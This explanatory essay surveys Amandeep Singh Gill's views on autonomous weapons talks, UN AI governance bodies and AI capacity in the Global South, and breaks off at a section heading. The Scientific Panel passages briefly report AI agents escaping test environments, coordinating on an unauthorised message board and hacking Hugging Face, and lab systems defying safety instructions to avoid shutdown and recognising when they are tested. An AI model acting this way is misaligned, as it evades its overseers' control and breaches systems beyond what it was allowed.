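# Amandeep Singh Gill's public views on AI risk and global AI governance

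## Gill's career and the talks on autonomous weapons

Amandeep Singh Gill is the United Nations Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and coordinates the organisation's work on AI. He trained as an engineer at Panjab University in Chandigarh. In 1992 he joined India's diplomatic service, where he spent much of his career on arms control. He headed the foreign ministry's disarmament division from 2013 to 2016 and then, according to the United Nations' *Mr. Amandeep Singh Gill*, was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva until 2018. His doctorate, from King's College London, was on nuclear learning in multilateral forums, roughly how governments revise their ideas about nuclear weapons by negotiating with one another. From 2018 to 2019 he ran the secretariat of the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Melinda Gates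 and Jack Ma chaired, and he then led a research collaborative on AI and health. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed him envoy on technology in June 2022, and he has held his present title since January 2025.

Gill explained how the UN takes decisions in the Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023), a podcast with the technology ethicist Wendell Wallach and Anja Kaspersen, a former UN disarmament official who had worked alongside him in Geneva. Member states are formally equal, so every country has a say, and UN forums often seek consensus among governments that understand a technology to very different degrees. This slows decisions, which Gill accepts for the sake of including everyone. A Secretary-General can move faster on his own authority, as Guterres did when he set up the digital cooperation panel, but such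 a panel can only advise. When the General Assembly gives a mandate, member states pass a resolution and then negotiate the result themselves. They negotiated the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, in this way and adopted it in September 2024. The talks on autonomous weapons also take place at the UN, but they answer to the parties of a particular treaty.

### The ten principles of 2018

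In 2014 the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began informal discussions of autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. A formal group of governmental experts followed, and Gill chaired it in 2017 and 2018. The group could adopt its report only by consensus.

In August 2018 the CCW Group of Governmental Experts agreed on ten principles. Gill credits them to all 125 states then party to the Convention. The group's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists only 84 parties as taking part, though they include China, Israel, Russia and the United States. The principles were officially called "possible guiding principles", and the states affirmed them without prejudice to later decisions.

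Under the principles, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and this applies throughout the weapon's life, from design onward. Any such weapon must operate within a responsible chain of human command. When states develop or acquire a new weapon, they must determine whether international law would forbid its use. They should also consider hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists, and assess risks during design and testing. Policymakers should not describe the weapons as if they were people. Other principles weigh against regulation. States should consider how autonomous weapons might help them comply with the law, and should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The last principle endorses the Convention as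 an appropriate framework for the issue, and none of the principles prohibits any weapon.

As chair, Gill also gave the delegates a diagram that became known as the "sunrise slide". It marks the points where people and machines interact: political direction before development; research; testing and certification; deployment and command; use or abort; and assessment afterwards. Some delegations agreed that no single point could describe the human role. Kaspersen later defended the reference to a "responsible" chain of command on similar grounds. She and Wallach had long doubted that "meaningful human control", a common phrase in the debate, was a cure-all, because a person "in the loop" cannot easily control such a system once an army has embedded it.

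Richard Moyes reviewed the principles one by one in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), published by Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. He found little in them that states had not already accepted. He thought the line affirming that humanitarian law applies added nothing, because no state had ever argued otherwise. In 2023 Gill chose the same line as his example of the principles' value, because it gives states a fixed standard however the technology develops. The line may be useful as a standard even if no state had disputed it, but its adoption would then be poor evidence that the talks changed any state's position.

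Moyes's more substantial complaint was that the principles do not deal with a gap in accountability. An army can authorise a weapon to act so freely that the commander remains accountable on paper but is no longer reasonably responsible for what happens. Moyes did find the warning against treating machines as people useful, because those who object that a machine cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate unintentionally imply that the judgement is the machine's job, when the law assigns it to people.

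Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. ICT4Peace (2018), a foundation that took part in the session, reported that many states called for a treaty or a political declaration, but that the group rejected both after eight extra hours of talks and kept its existing mandate. Acheson (2018), in *Mind the downward spiral*, called the outcome a frustrating end to the fifth year of work. The Convention's parties adopted the list of principles in 2019, with an eleventh on human-machine interaction. Principles came first in Geneva partly because the states could not reach consensus on anything else.

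### The argument of "The Long View"

Gill nevertheless thought the order was right, and gave his reasons in a 2019 essay written in his own name, *Artificial Intelligence and International Security: The Long View*. He began by asking what is new. Cruise missiles and automatic air-defence guns have been around for decades, but they follow fixed rules, whereas machine learning draws on training data in ways that programmers cannot always see. He wrote that "the prospect of losing human control" could eventually set AI weapons apart. He closed by suggesting that their effects on international security could match or exceed those of the nuclear revolution. He gave no measure for this, and conceded that AI's effect on the balance of power is as hard to foresee as the internet's once was.

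Gill argued that even if the stakes resemble those of nuclear weapons, the remedy cannot resemble nuclear arms control, for several reasons. Arms control usually covers things inspectors can count, such as tanks, aircraft and missiles. Lethal autonomy is a capability that spreads through many kinds of weapons, so there is no discrete object to cap. The technology also changes about every six months, too fast for rigid rules. Verification is harder as well. Inspectors can look for the production pathways to a nuclear or chemical weapon, but for autonomous weapons they would have to check training data and algorithms against an agreed rule. (In a note, Gill allowed that AI might make traditional verification much cheaper.) Finally, private companies own the intellectual property and employ the best people, but they have no seat in disarmament forums.

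These arguments are strongest against treaties that limit the number of weapons and rely on inspections. They are weaker against a rule about conduct, such as a ban on attacks that no human has approved, because such a rule needs no inventory and humanitarian law already contains many like it. The ban on blinding laser weapons, which Moyes cites as having done no harm to civilian technology, also works without a count of lasers. Kaspersen took a harder line in the Carnegie Council podcast, saying that with AI, states can agree only on what they know they can verify. If she is right, states cannot yet agree even on a simple rule of conduct. Gill's position was milder, since he held that binding norms would "eventually be necessary".

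Others have since raised much the same objections to applying nuclear precedents to AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works and found that critics cite AI's general-purpose nature, the difficulty of detecting it and the role of private developers. Hatz argues that the comparison remains useful because it shows, among other things, which methods will fail, which is how Gill had used it six years earlier.

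In the meantime he wanted principles and engineering standards, which can shape a technology while it is still young. He also wanted informal dialogues in which officials, companies and scholars share good practice and cautionary experience. His favourite precedent is the permissive action link, a device for securing nuclear weapons. Americans leaked the idea to the Soviets in an informal dialogue because safer weapons on both sides benefited everyone. But Hatz reports, from research on nuclear safety cooperation, that the more complex a safety technology is, the more trust and technical cooperation its transfer requires, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Gill had written that trust was the first casualty of the struggle for AI dominance.

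### Four risks to stability

In *A New Arms Race and Global Stability* (2020), Gill turned from the law of war to the danger of war between major powers and set out four risks that analysts had raised.

A state that can fight without losing soldiers may resort to lethal force more readily. An arms race may start because rivals cannot see what the other side has. Nuclear tests and missile launches were visible, but algorithms and their training data are opaque, and each side probably overestimates the other's military intent and capability. (Gill warned in 2024 of a Cold War over AI.) In a tense face-off, autonomous systems could cause miscalculation and unintended escalation. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles provide that assurance because an enemy cannot find them. If AI made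 it easy to track them from port to their patrol stations, an adversary might be able to destroy them first. A weaker state might also put immature AI into very destructive weapons to try to restore the balance.

Gill wrote that the nature and extent of the arms race were hard to discern and that the contest was still largely commercial. He hoped that nuclear planners' preference for hardwired systems with known failure rates would keep AI out of their arsenals for a while.

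Gill made three proposals that go beyond a statement of principles. He asked states to discuss autonomous weapons in their existing disarmament and arms control dialogues, to better understand one another's intentions and capabilities. He asked the nuclear powers for political understandings that would discourage combining strategic weapons with AI-based decision support, the software that assesses a situation and advises commanders. And he wanted the Geneva group to agree that each country would review its autonomous weapons against humanitarian law and exclude those that cannot comply. States would also exchange information on the quality of human supervision, to identify and avoid situations in which the fighting moves too fast for a person to supervise. Gill called the aim a "gift of time", a phrase he borrowed from Jonathan Schell, who had argued for abolishing nuclear weapons.

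The proposal about existing dialogues is hard to reconcile with "The Long View", where he wrote that adding AI to traditional arms control talks would be unhelpful because it invites false analogies. He did not explain the change. The appeal to nuclear powers is the most practical of the three, since it concerns a few states and a fairly specific practice, and a political understanding does not need 125 signatures. The proposal on reviews relies on each state to examine itself.

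### Wallach's objection and Gill's reply

Wallach, who had testified at the first informal meeting in 2014, argued against patience in the 2023 podcast. He said that new technologies are deployed quickly and become entrenched, after which reform is nearly impossible. Many people suspected, he said, that one side or the other would use autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and he feared that each deployment would give other countries a justification for their own. Outsiders might not notice, because the difference between a human and a machine making the decision may be only software code or a switch. He argued that in these conditions, trying to get every detail right makes it harder to get anything done.

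Gill and Wallach both start from the premise that technology moves faster than diplomacy. Gill agreed that "time is of the essence" and that the discussion had to produce results, and he did not defend the pace of the talks. He also relayed the position of Guterres, who had held since 2018 that machines should not have the power to decide over life and death. Earlier in the conversation, Gill had argued for starting with principles because a treaty takes a long time and the text that finally wins consensus may be a common denominator that means little. Shared principles, in his view, begin to influence how people develop a technology much sooner.

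Gill had little evidence that the principles had changed what armed forces do, which would help to settle the disagreement. He mentioned an exercise by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, which found militaries referring to the principles a couple of years after their adoption. "At least they are being referenced, downloaded, and looked at," he said. He admitted that no mechanism exists to check compliance, apart from the national weapons reviews that some countries carry out. This is a serious gap for an approach that relies on practice instead of law, and Gill acknowledged this when he warned that people will tire of principles that nobody puts into practice. Asked whether Russia's conduct in Ukraine had made effective rules impossible, he answered that military matters were no longer in his remit, but added that professional armed forces everywhere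 have an interest in upholding humanitarian law.

### The outcome of November 2026

Guterres had called on states to conclude a legally binding agreement by 2026. The Convention, which now has 128 parties, held a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, Brazil and six other states proposed starting negotiations. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

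Løvold (2026) describes the last night of negotiations in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group critical of the result, and based some of the account on what delegates said in the corridors. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol. To win over Russia and the United States, its supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected. By 3:30 a.m. both were gone. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. Negotiators told NPR that it was better than nothing (*Killer robots*, 2026).

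Autonomous weapons are now in use, as Wallach expected, but accounts differ on how widely. UN News' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) said in July that they were already the norm on the battlefield. The Associated Press, citing activists, reported only select instances of drones that strike independently and no widespread use.

Gill can claim that the principles lasted, and they served as the building blocks he said they were meant to be. In the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the working draft that preceded the conference, states again affirmed that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. They also added measures such as realistic testing and precautions against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much.

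They did not bring a treaty nearer, however. Gill's case for agreeing on principles first makes sense if states disagree because they do not yet understand the subject or one another. By 2026 most of the parties understood it well enough to want negotiations, and the obstacle was a few military powers with a veto, which more shared understanding would not remove. The thin common denominator that Gill feared from a hurried treaty came about anyway, eight years after the principles. A treaty would not necessarily have succeeded in 2018 either, since the attempt to begin one failed that year under the same consensus rule.

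The failure is therefore stronger evidence against the forum than against the order of work. In the last of the principles, states had endorsed the forum by calling the Convention "an appropriate framework" for the issue, though Moyes pointed out in 2019 that they had not written "the appropriate" framework. Løvold now concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

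## The UN advisory body, scientific panel and Global Dialogue

Gill had no treaty body to work through on civilian AI. As envoy, he has argued for a looser arrangement in which the UN provides evidence and a place to meet, and governments regulate.

In September 2023, Peltz (2023) asked Gill in an Associated Press interview, *The UN’s tech policy chief is optimistic about AI*, what the UN could bring to AI that others could not. Gill answered that it could bring inclusiveness, legitimacy and authority. The UN includes many more countries than the other initiatives do. It has a record of helping governments manage biological, chemical, nuclear and space technology, both by spreading peaceful uses and by preventing misuse. It can also tie new commitments on AI to human rights treaties that governments have already signed. Those governments have a duty to prevent AI products from shutting out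 communities, and Gill thought this created "a kind of compliance pressure" beyond moral authority. He also hoped for agreement on an "agile, distributed model" of governance, in which many linked bodies share the work of making and overseeing rules without a central authority running them all.

In May 2026 he was more explicit about this limit. He told a conference at Seattle University by video that AI governance is a "sovereign decision", GeekWire (2026) reported, meaning that the UN will not tell countries how to regulate. It will bring discussions that used to take place in separate bodies onto a "horizontal platform", where officials from all 193 member states can learn from one another. This is compatible with his point about authority, since a state can write its own AI law and still have duties under a treaty. But the pressure he described works only on governments that care about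 being seen to break their commitments, and he named no penalty for the others.

### Guterres and a central agency

Guterres had sounded keener on a strong institution. In June 2023, according to SBS, he said he "would be favourable to" an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, though he noted that only member states could create one. The next month, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls for a new UN entity to administer agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance". He named three possible models with very different powers: the atomic energy agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for national regulators to apply; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which only assesses research. He was therefore open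 to a central agency but had not settled on one. Like Gill, he expected AI to be hard to govern, partly because the tools cross borders almost without trace.

The High-level Advisory Body on AI worked for 12 months from October 2023. Its 39 members, including Gill, came from 33 countries, and the United Nations selected them from over 2,000 nominations. They served in a personal capacity. Their final report records a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point, so it is weak evidence of Gill's own views.

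*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, did not recommend creating an AI agency for the time being. It said that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. It proposed seven lighter measures: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network of centres to build skills, a fund, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to act as "glue". The United Nations (2024) presented the package as the foundation of a "globally inclusive and distributed architecture", a phrase close to one Gill had used a year before.

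The Advisory Body also gave three examples of what might justify a stronger institution: the prospect of AI that nobody could control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. The members warned that a response may come too late if it waits for the threat to emerge, which makes such thresholds a risky basis for a decision.

By 2026 the first threshold looked much closer. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September the scientific panel the UN had since set up described an escape by AI agents built by OpenAI. In July the agents had broken out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is now harder to argue that the risks do not justify an agency,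 but the argument that governments would not accept one is as strong as before.

### Fragmentation and the Global Digital Compact

Gill warns of two kinds of fragmentation, gaps that no rule covers and bodies that work at cross purposes, both of which he described to the Carnegie Council in 2023. He suspected that UN agencies were also working at cross purposes, and asked whether they were competing for funds and coming up with similar ideas separately. In February 2026 he conceded that the many AI forums now running at once also mean fragmentation (Cheney, 2026, *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*).

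The Advisory Body had tried to measure the gaps by counting which countries took part in seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. The body also found that standards bodies had not agreed on definitions of fairness, safety or transparency.

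The Global Digital Compact was a first attempt at a remedy. Gill told the Carnegie Council that it followed earlier UN compacts on migration and refugees, in which governments updated their shared norms and began to meet regularly without negotiating a treaty. In the Compact, states committed to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025, according to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026). The Compact also led to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to every member state.

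Gill discussed the remedy again in BMZ Digital's *5 Questions for…Amandeep Singh Gill*, an interview for the German development ministry's digital platform. The interview is undated but seems to come from early 2025, because it uses the title Gill took that January and the interviewer describes Mustafa Suleyman's warning of a "coming wave", from a September 2023 book, as a year and a half old. Gill called for a global approach to AI governance "rather than fragmented, nation-specific strategies". He also asked for room for "diverse regulatory approaches" that respect social and cultural differences.

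The two wishes are compatible if the global part consists of shared evidence, shared definitions and safety tests whose results other countries accept, while national laws can differ. A forum where governments compare their rules would help with this, and might also show some of them that they differ less than they thought.

It would not settle disagreements of substance, and Gill listed several in the same interview: whether rules should be binding, how to weigh access against safety, and whether to give priority to present or future harms. Two governments may understand each other's answers and still pass incompatible laws, which lets developers work from whichever country has the least demanding rules. In aviation, the Advisory Body noted, a plane from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit. Countries enforce common aviation standards by restricting access to their markets,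 but the Global Dialogue has no similar means of enforcement. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, may be a better precedent for Gill because it works without a treaty. Its members review one another, and countries that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. Similar reviews would let the Dialogue do more than compare countries' approaches, while leaving lawmaking to each state.

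### Norms, "software reboots" and companies

In late July 2024, Gill agreed with an interviewer for TIME's *Amandeep Singh Gill* that AI develops much faster than governments respond. He thought, as he had in 2019, that the tools of arms control were inadequate. He proposed a better mix of soft norms, such as principles and voluntary commitments, and hard norms, meaning binding law, partly because hard norms were difficult to negotiate at the time. But he acknowledged that if commitments are only voluntary, "the accountability gap increases".

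He also wanted governments to update their understanding of the technology and its implications almost constantly, through what he called "software reboots", which would include regular scientific assessments. He wanted to involve the companies that know most, because he saw a gap between developers and regulators and a further one between both groups and diplomats. He suggested that executives might leave a meeting persuaded that something was wrong and fix it, even if they would never say so for fear that governments would "pick up the regulatory pen".

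This last idea is the weakest, because outsiders cannot tell a company that quietly fixes a problem from one that does nothing. Gill had faced a similar difficulty with the 2018 principles on autonomous weapons, because he could not show their effect on armies. The reboots are easier to judge, because the UN has since set up the body that is supposed to provide them.

### The Scientific Panel and its first report

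The Scientific Panel is modelled on the climate panel. Its 40 members assess evidence and make no rules. The chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists two members each from the United States, China and Germany and one from each of 34 other countries, eight of them African. By the Panel's figures, the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. The two countries hold a tenth of the seats, an arrangement meant to let other countries be heard.

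The preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 and represents a broad consensus of the members. A comprehensive report is due in 2027. The members found that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. They credited AI with benefits including earlier detection of breast cancer and predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. The present harms they named include AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, help with cyberattacks, and chatbots that agree with whatever users believe. Investigators have linked such chatbots to severe mental health incidents and some deaths.

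The Scientific Panel said plainly that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It reported that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Dozens of governance instruments are already in use, but they are fragmented and their effectiveness is rarely measured. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

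The members also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but it may come too late. This is a problem for Gill's reboots. The Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. Shorter thematic briefs make up for some of the delay. The brief on the Hugging Face attack appeared about two months after the event, which is quick by UN standards.

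A more basic doubt is whether the model used for climate science suits AI. Kerry (2024) wrote in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint* that climate scientists can draw on a vast record of weather observations, whereas most data about AI are unknown outside a small group of experts. The Panel came close to agreeing when it called the institutions needed for independent assessment "embryonic". It can summarise what companies and outside researchers publish, but the quality of its work depends on what they disclose.

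Gill welcomed the report in a release from the United Nations (2026). He said that the benefits of AI go where institutions, skills and data already exist, and that these realities were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". He overstates what a preliminary survey of other people's research can establish, and a government that objects to the Panel can easily set the report aside.

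### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that governments, technology companies, academics and civil society attended, and the programme included a presentation of the Panel's findings. UN News reported that Guterres called for far-reaching worldwide controls on AI in his speech. Those controls were more than the meeting could deliver. On the second day, speakers including Chima (*APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, 2026) discussed how the various AI dialogues might complement one another.

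The Dialogue does not negotiate agreements but produces a summary of each meeting. According to Oweke in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, the summaries from Geneva and from a second meeting feed into consultations among governments on common priorities, and the consultations then inform a review of the Compact. The second meeting is in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that this path to a decision sets the Dialogue apart from the AI summits that individual countries host, whose pledges have had uncertain effects. The path is long, though, and the Geneva meeting has not yet changed any country's rules.

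### Critics of the UN's role

The Advisory Body's interim report had promised an agile and networked approach that would make the most of existing work. In August 2024, after a draft of the final report leaked, Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, argued that the draft would instead make the UN Secretariat a "superstructure" over functions that others already performed. In Kerry's reading, a policy forum would set the framework for cooperation, and a standards exchange would judge the work of the standards bodies. Kerry argued that a need for global cooperation did not prove a need for global governance. Kerry also thought it natural for the G7 countries to have moved first, because AI was most advanced there, and said the count of 118 excluded countries did not reflect the part that states such as Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria played in other groups.

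Three weeks later the Advisory Body published its final text, which kept the functions that had worried Kerry, including the power to evaluate standards. The text also described the AI office as light and said the UN should know where to "step aside". Kerry had correctly judged how ambitious the draft was, but the Panel and the Dialogue have no authority over anyone, so no superstructure has appeared.

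In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) later made a fuller case for a "network of networks" and named Guterres among those who wanted a central body. Gill is closer to their position than to the one they attribute to Guterres, his superior, and he and the paper's writers mainly disagree about duplication. Kerry and colleagues see overlapping efforts as natural experiments that also protect against any single failure. Gill considers them wasteful, and he told TIME that a few countries and institutions with partial membership cannot govern AI internationally. He has the stronger argument on membership, because overlapping efforts are of little use to a country that is included in none of them. Kerry and colleagues accept some of this, since they want poorer countries to have more access to standards bodies and see a leading role for the UN in AI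 for development.

Wallach raised a deeper doubt in the 2023 podcast. He said that some technology companies were more powerful than all but a few states, that few states understood the technology, and that it might be necessary to build something outside the UN or in partnership with it. Gill replied, on the Carnegie Council programme, that no other forum includes every country, and that the UN already has human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals to build on. When Wallach pressed him about the Security Council and the difficulty of consensus, Gill acknowledged these weaknesses, saying that the UN reflects the world of 1945 and needs more digital expertise of its own. His answer explains why the world would want the UN to do this work but gives little evidence that it can.

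The United States government objects on principle. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the UN's appointment of the Panel's members in February 2026, according to Cheney. At a Security Council meeting on the risks of frontier AI on 23 September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, the Center on International Cooperation reported.

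Gill's design leaves regulation to sovereign states, and the Panel may not even recommend policies. Even so, the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, voted against the Panel's members. This was a sharp change from 2024, when Gill told TIME that there was a window for cooperation because the United States and China had each supported the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. The two countries have since made a narrow deal on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation lists separately from the UN's own processes. That fits Kerry and colleagues' prediction that the UN would offer the two powers little room for deep cooperation. In the Cheney interview, Gill looked to other countries for support. He described the approach as now "member state-owned" and hoped that many more countries would each lead on some part of it. There is interest in the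 subject, since 128 of 194 speakers in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

Member states will decide what to do with the new bodies when they review the Compact, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. They could let the Dialogue negotiate agreements, start work on a legal instrument, or close both bodies. Guterres, who convened the Advisory Body and appointed Gill, steps down at the end of 2026 after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the time of his departure a critical moment for AI governance. His successor will choose the envoy who prepares the review.

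## The proposed AI fund and the place of the Global South

Every government can take part in the Global Dialogue, but governments also need engineers, data and computers if they want to use AI or check what they buy. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Gill promoted two proposals for supplying these: a global fund of up to $3 billion for the 80 or 90 countries most at risk of falling behind, and a network of training centres. The summit was the first in its series held in the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Gill described both proposals to the Indian news agency ANI on 17 February, in an interview carried by New Kerala's *UN Envoy* and Asianet Newsable.

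Gill presented the proposals as Guterres's. Two days later Guterres argued for them himself, warning that many countries would be "logged out" of the AI age without investment, according to UN News' *Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all* (2026). He said that $3 billion was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of companies that take in more than $300 billion a year.

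### A say and the means

Gill wants poorer countries to have a say in the rules for AI and the means to build and use it. He told TIME in 2024 that inclusion in governance mattered most, because the rules should reflect these countries' needs. He did not want "someone deciding 'this is good for you. Please take it.'" This is partly an argument about knowledge, since outsiders are likely to misjudge a country's needs if nobody from that country takes part in the decision.

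He gave his reason for wanting them to have the means in his 2023 interview with Peltz, where he said that the dichotomy of "promise and peril" comes up mostly among people who can already build AI. They can weigh its benefits against its dangers, but a country without access has no benefits or dangers to weigh. Gill wanted "access to opportunity" to be just as prominent in the debate. In a July 2026 United Nations release, he added that AI "will not close divides by itself" and can leave communities dependent on systems that others designed without them in mind.

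Gill connected the two aims in May 2026, when, according to GeekWire, he said that governance frameworks mean little if countries lack the capacity to take part. Countries have joined AI discussions faster than they have built that capacity. Guterres said in November that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never before joined any discussion on AI (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). But a country can send a diplomat to a meeting without having any AI engineers, and a government that cannot test a model has to rely on the seller's claims about it.

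### The recipe for AI sovereignty

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to make its own choices about AI without depending wholly on foreign companies or governments. Gill told ANI that the way to achieve it depends on a country's stage of development, but he suggested starting with data sets in local languages. The country should then train people to tune open models (which anyone may download and modify) to local conditions. Next it needs compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI), data centres and energy. He thought that spreading useful applications through the economy was a good quick start, even for a country that also wants to build its own large model.

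There is a good case for beginning with language, because foreign developers have little commercial reason to collect data in a language with few speakers, and the data keep their value when a better model comes along. The Scientific Panel's brief of November 2026 supports this. According to allAfrica, models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. The brief also recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages to find out where they fail. Testing costs much less than building a model and gives a government evidence to use in negotiations about rules.

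In the TIME interview, Gill gave the example of Bhashini, an Indian government project that lets people use AI in local languages. Farmers can ask questions in their own language and get answers based on their own data sets. He said that a chilli farmer and an avocado farmer have different problems, and that each can get the right advice "without hallucination", meaning without invented answers. Local data should make such errors rarer, but no language model avoids them entirely, and translation can introduce more.

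India is also unusually well placed because it has what Gill called an enormous talent pool. Lesotho, the first country to apply his office's guided method for writing a national AI strategy, had to start elsewhere. The launch programme, in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026), describes Lesotho's "entry question" as access to compute and infrastructure, under limits on energy and water. Gill's order may therefore suit countries that already have reliable electricity better than the poorest ones, which the fund is supposed to help first.

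The emphasis on sovereignty is a little awkward for him. The Tribune's *Amandeep Singh Gill calls for inclusive, unified global AI governance framework* reports his April 2025 warning that countries were pursuing sovereign strategies and in some cases competing for control over data and computing, which could deepen inequality. He wanted a framework that would support both sovereignty and cooperation. His answer to the tension is for countries to pool resources that few could afford alone.

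### Models of 50 to 70 billion parameters

Parameters are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model responds. Gill told ANI that "small" models with 50 to 70 billion parameters "have the most relevance", rather than those with thousands of billions. He attributed this view to the Advisory Body's analysis. Many engineers would not call a model with 50 billion parameters small, because they reserve the word for models that run on a laptop or phone.

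The claim is sound about cost. Each parameter commonly takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes of memory, which fits on two 80-gigabyte chips. A model with 2,000 billion parameters needs about 4,000 gigabytes, or at least 50 such chips. Compression reduces the memory both models need, but the larger one still costs more to run, and a university with a modest budget could run the smaller one.

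The claim is weaker if relevance is judged by ability. In 2026, models of this size are well behind frontier AI at long programming tasks, hard scientific problems and finding security flaws in software. A clinic that wants to translate leaflets may never notice the difference, but a central bank defending itself against attackers who use frontier models will. The number will also date quickly, because developers keep getting more out of models of a given size. Gill's point would last longer as advice to choose the cheapest model that passes tests on the actual task in the local language.

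Open models also give a country less independence than the word sovereignty suggests. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open Chinese ones. No supplier can take away a model that a country has already downloaded, but the country still inherits whatever the developer built into it and has to wait for the developer to release a better one.

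### Chips and "zip codes"

GeekWire reported in May 2026 that researchers and developers in all of Africa had fewer than 1,000 graphics chips available for training models on local-language data. The article gives no source for the figure and does not attribute it to Gill, so it is best treated as a rough indication. It also excludes AI chips used for other purposes. A shortage of chips in Africa is plausible, given the large share of the world's AI computing power that the Scientific Panel found in the United States and China.

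Gill complained in the same speech of an "immense concentration of tech power and wealth" in a few zip codes, most of them American. He named no companies, but the Seattle-based GeekWire pointed out that Amazon and Microsoft each have one of these zip codes. Gill had told Peltz in 2023 that the people in charge may be "very well-intentioned", but that democracy thrives on diversity, competition and openness. He also thought governments could address this concentration by promoting a more varied group of innovators.

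Gill explained his alternative most clearly at a meeting with African researchers, described in Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (October 2025). "We need a networked approach to capacity-building," he told them. He thought shared data collections were essential in the long run, and he wanted countries to develop models together so that each would use fewer resources. He contrasted this with data "being sucked into a few places" to serve a chase for superintelligence, which he feared could dehumanise people.

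The network of training centres applies the same idea. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, a summary of a session at the India summit, lists 14 countries that had nominated institutions by then, including Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Vietnam. By July the number had passed 20, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The network has advanced faster than the fund, probably because a country can offer a centre it already has.

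### What $3 billion would buy

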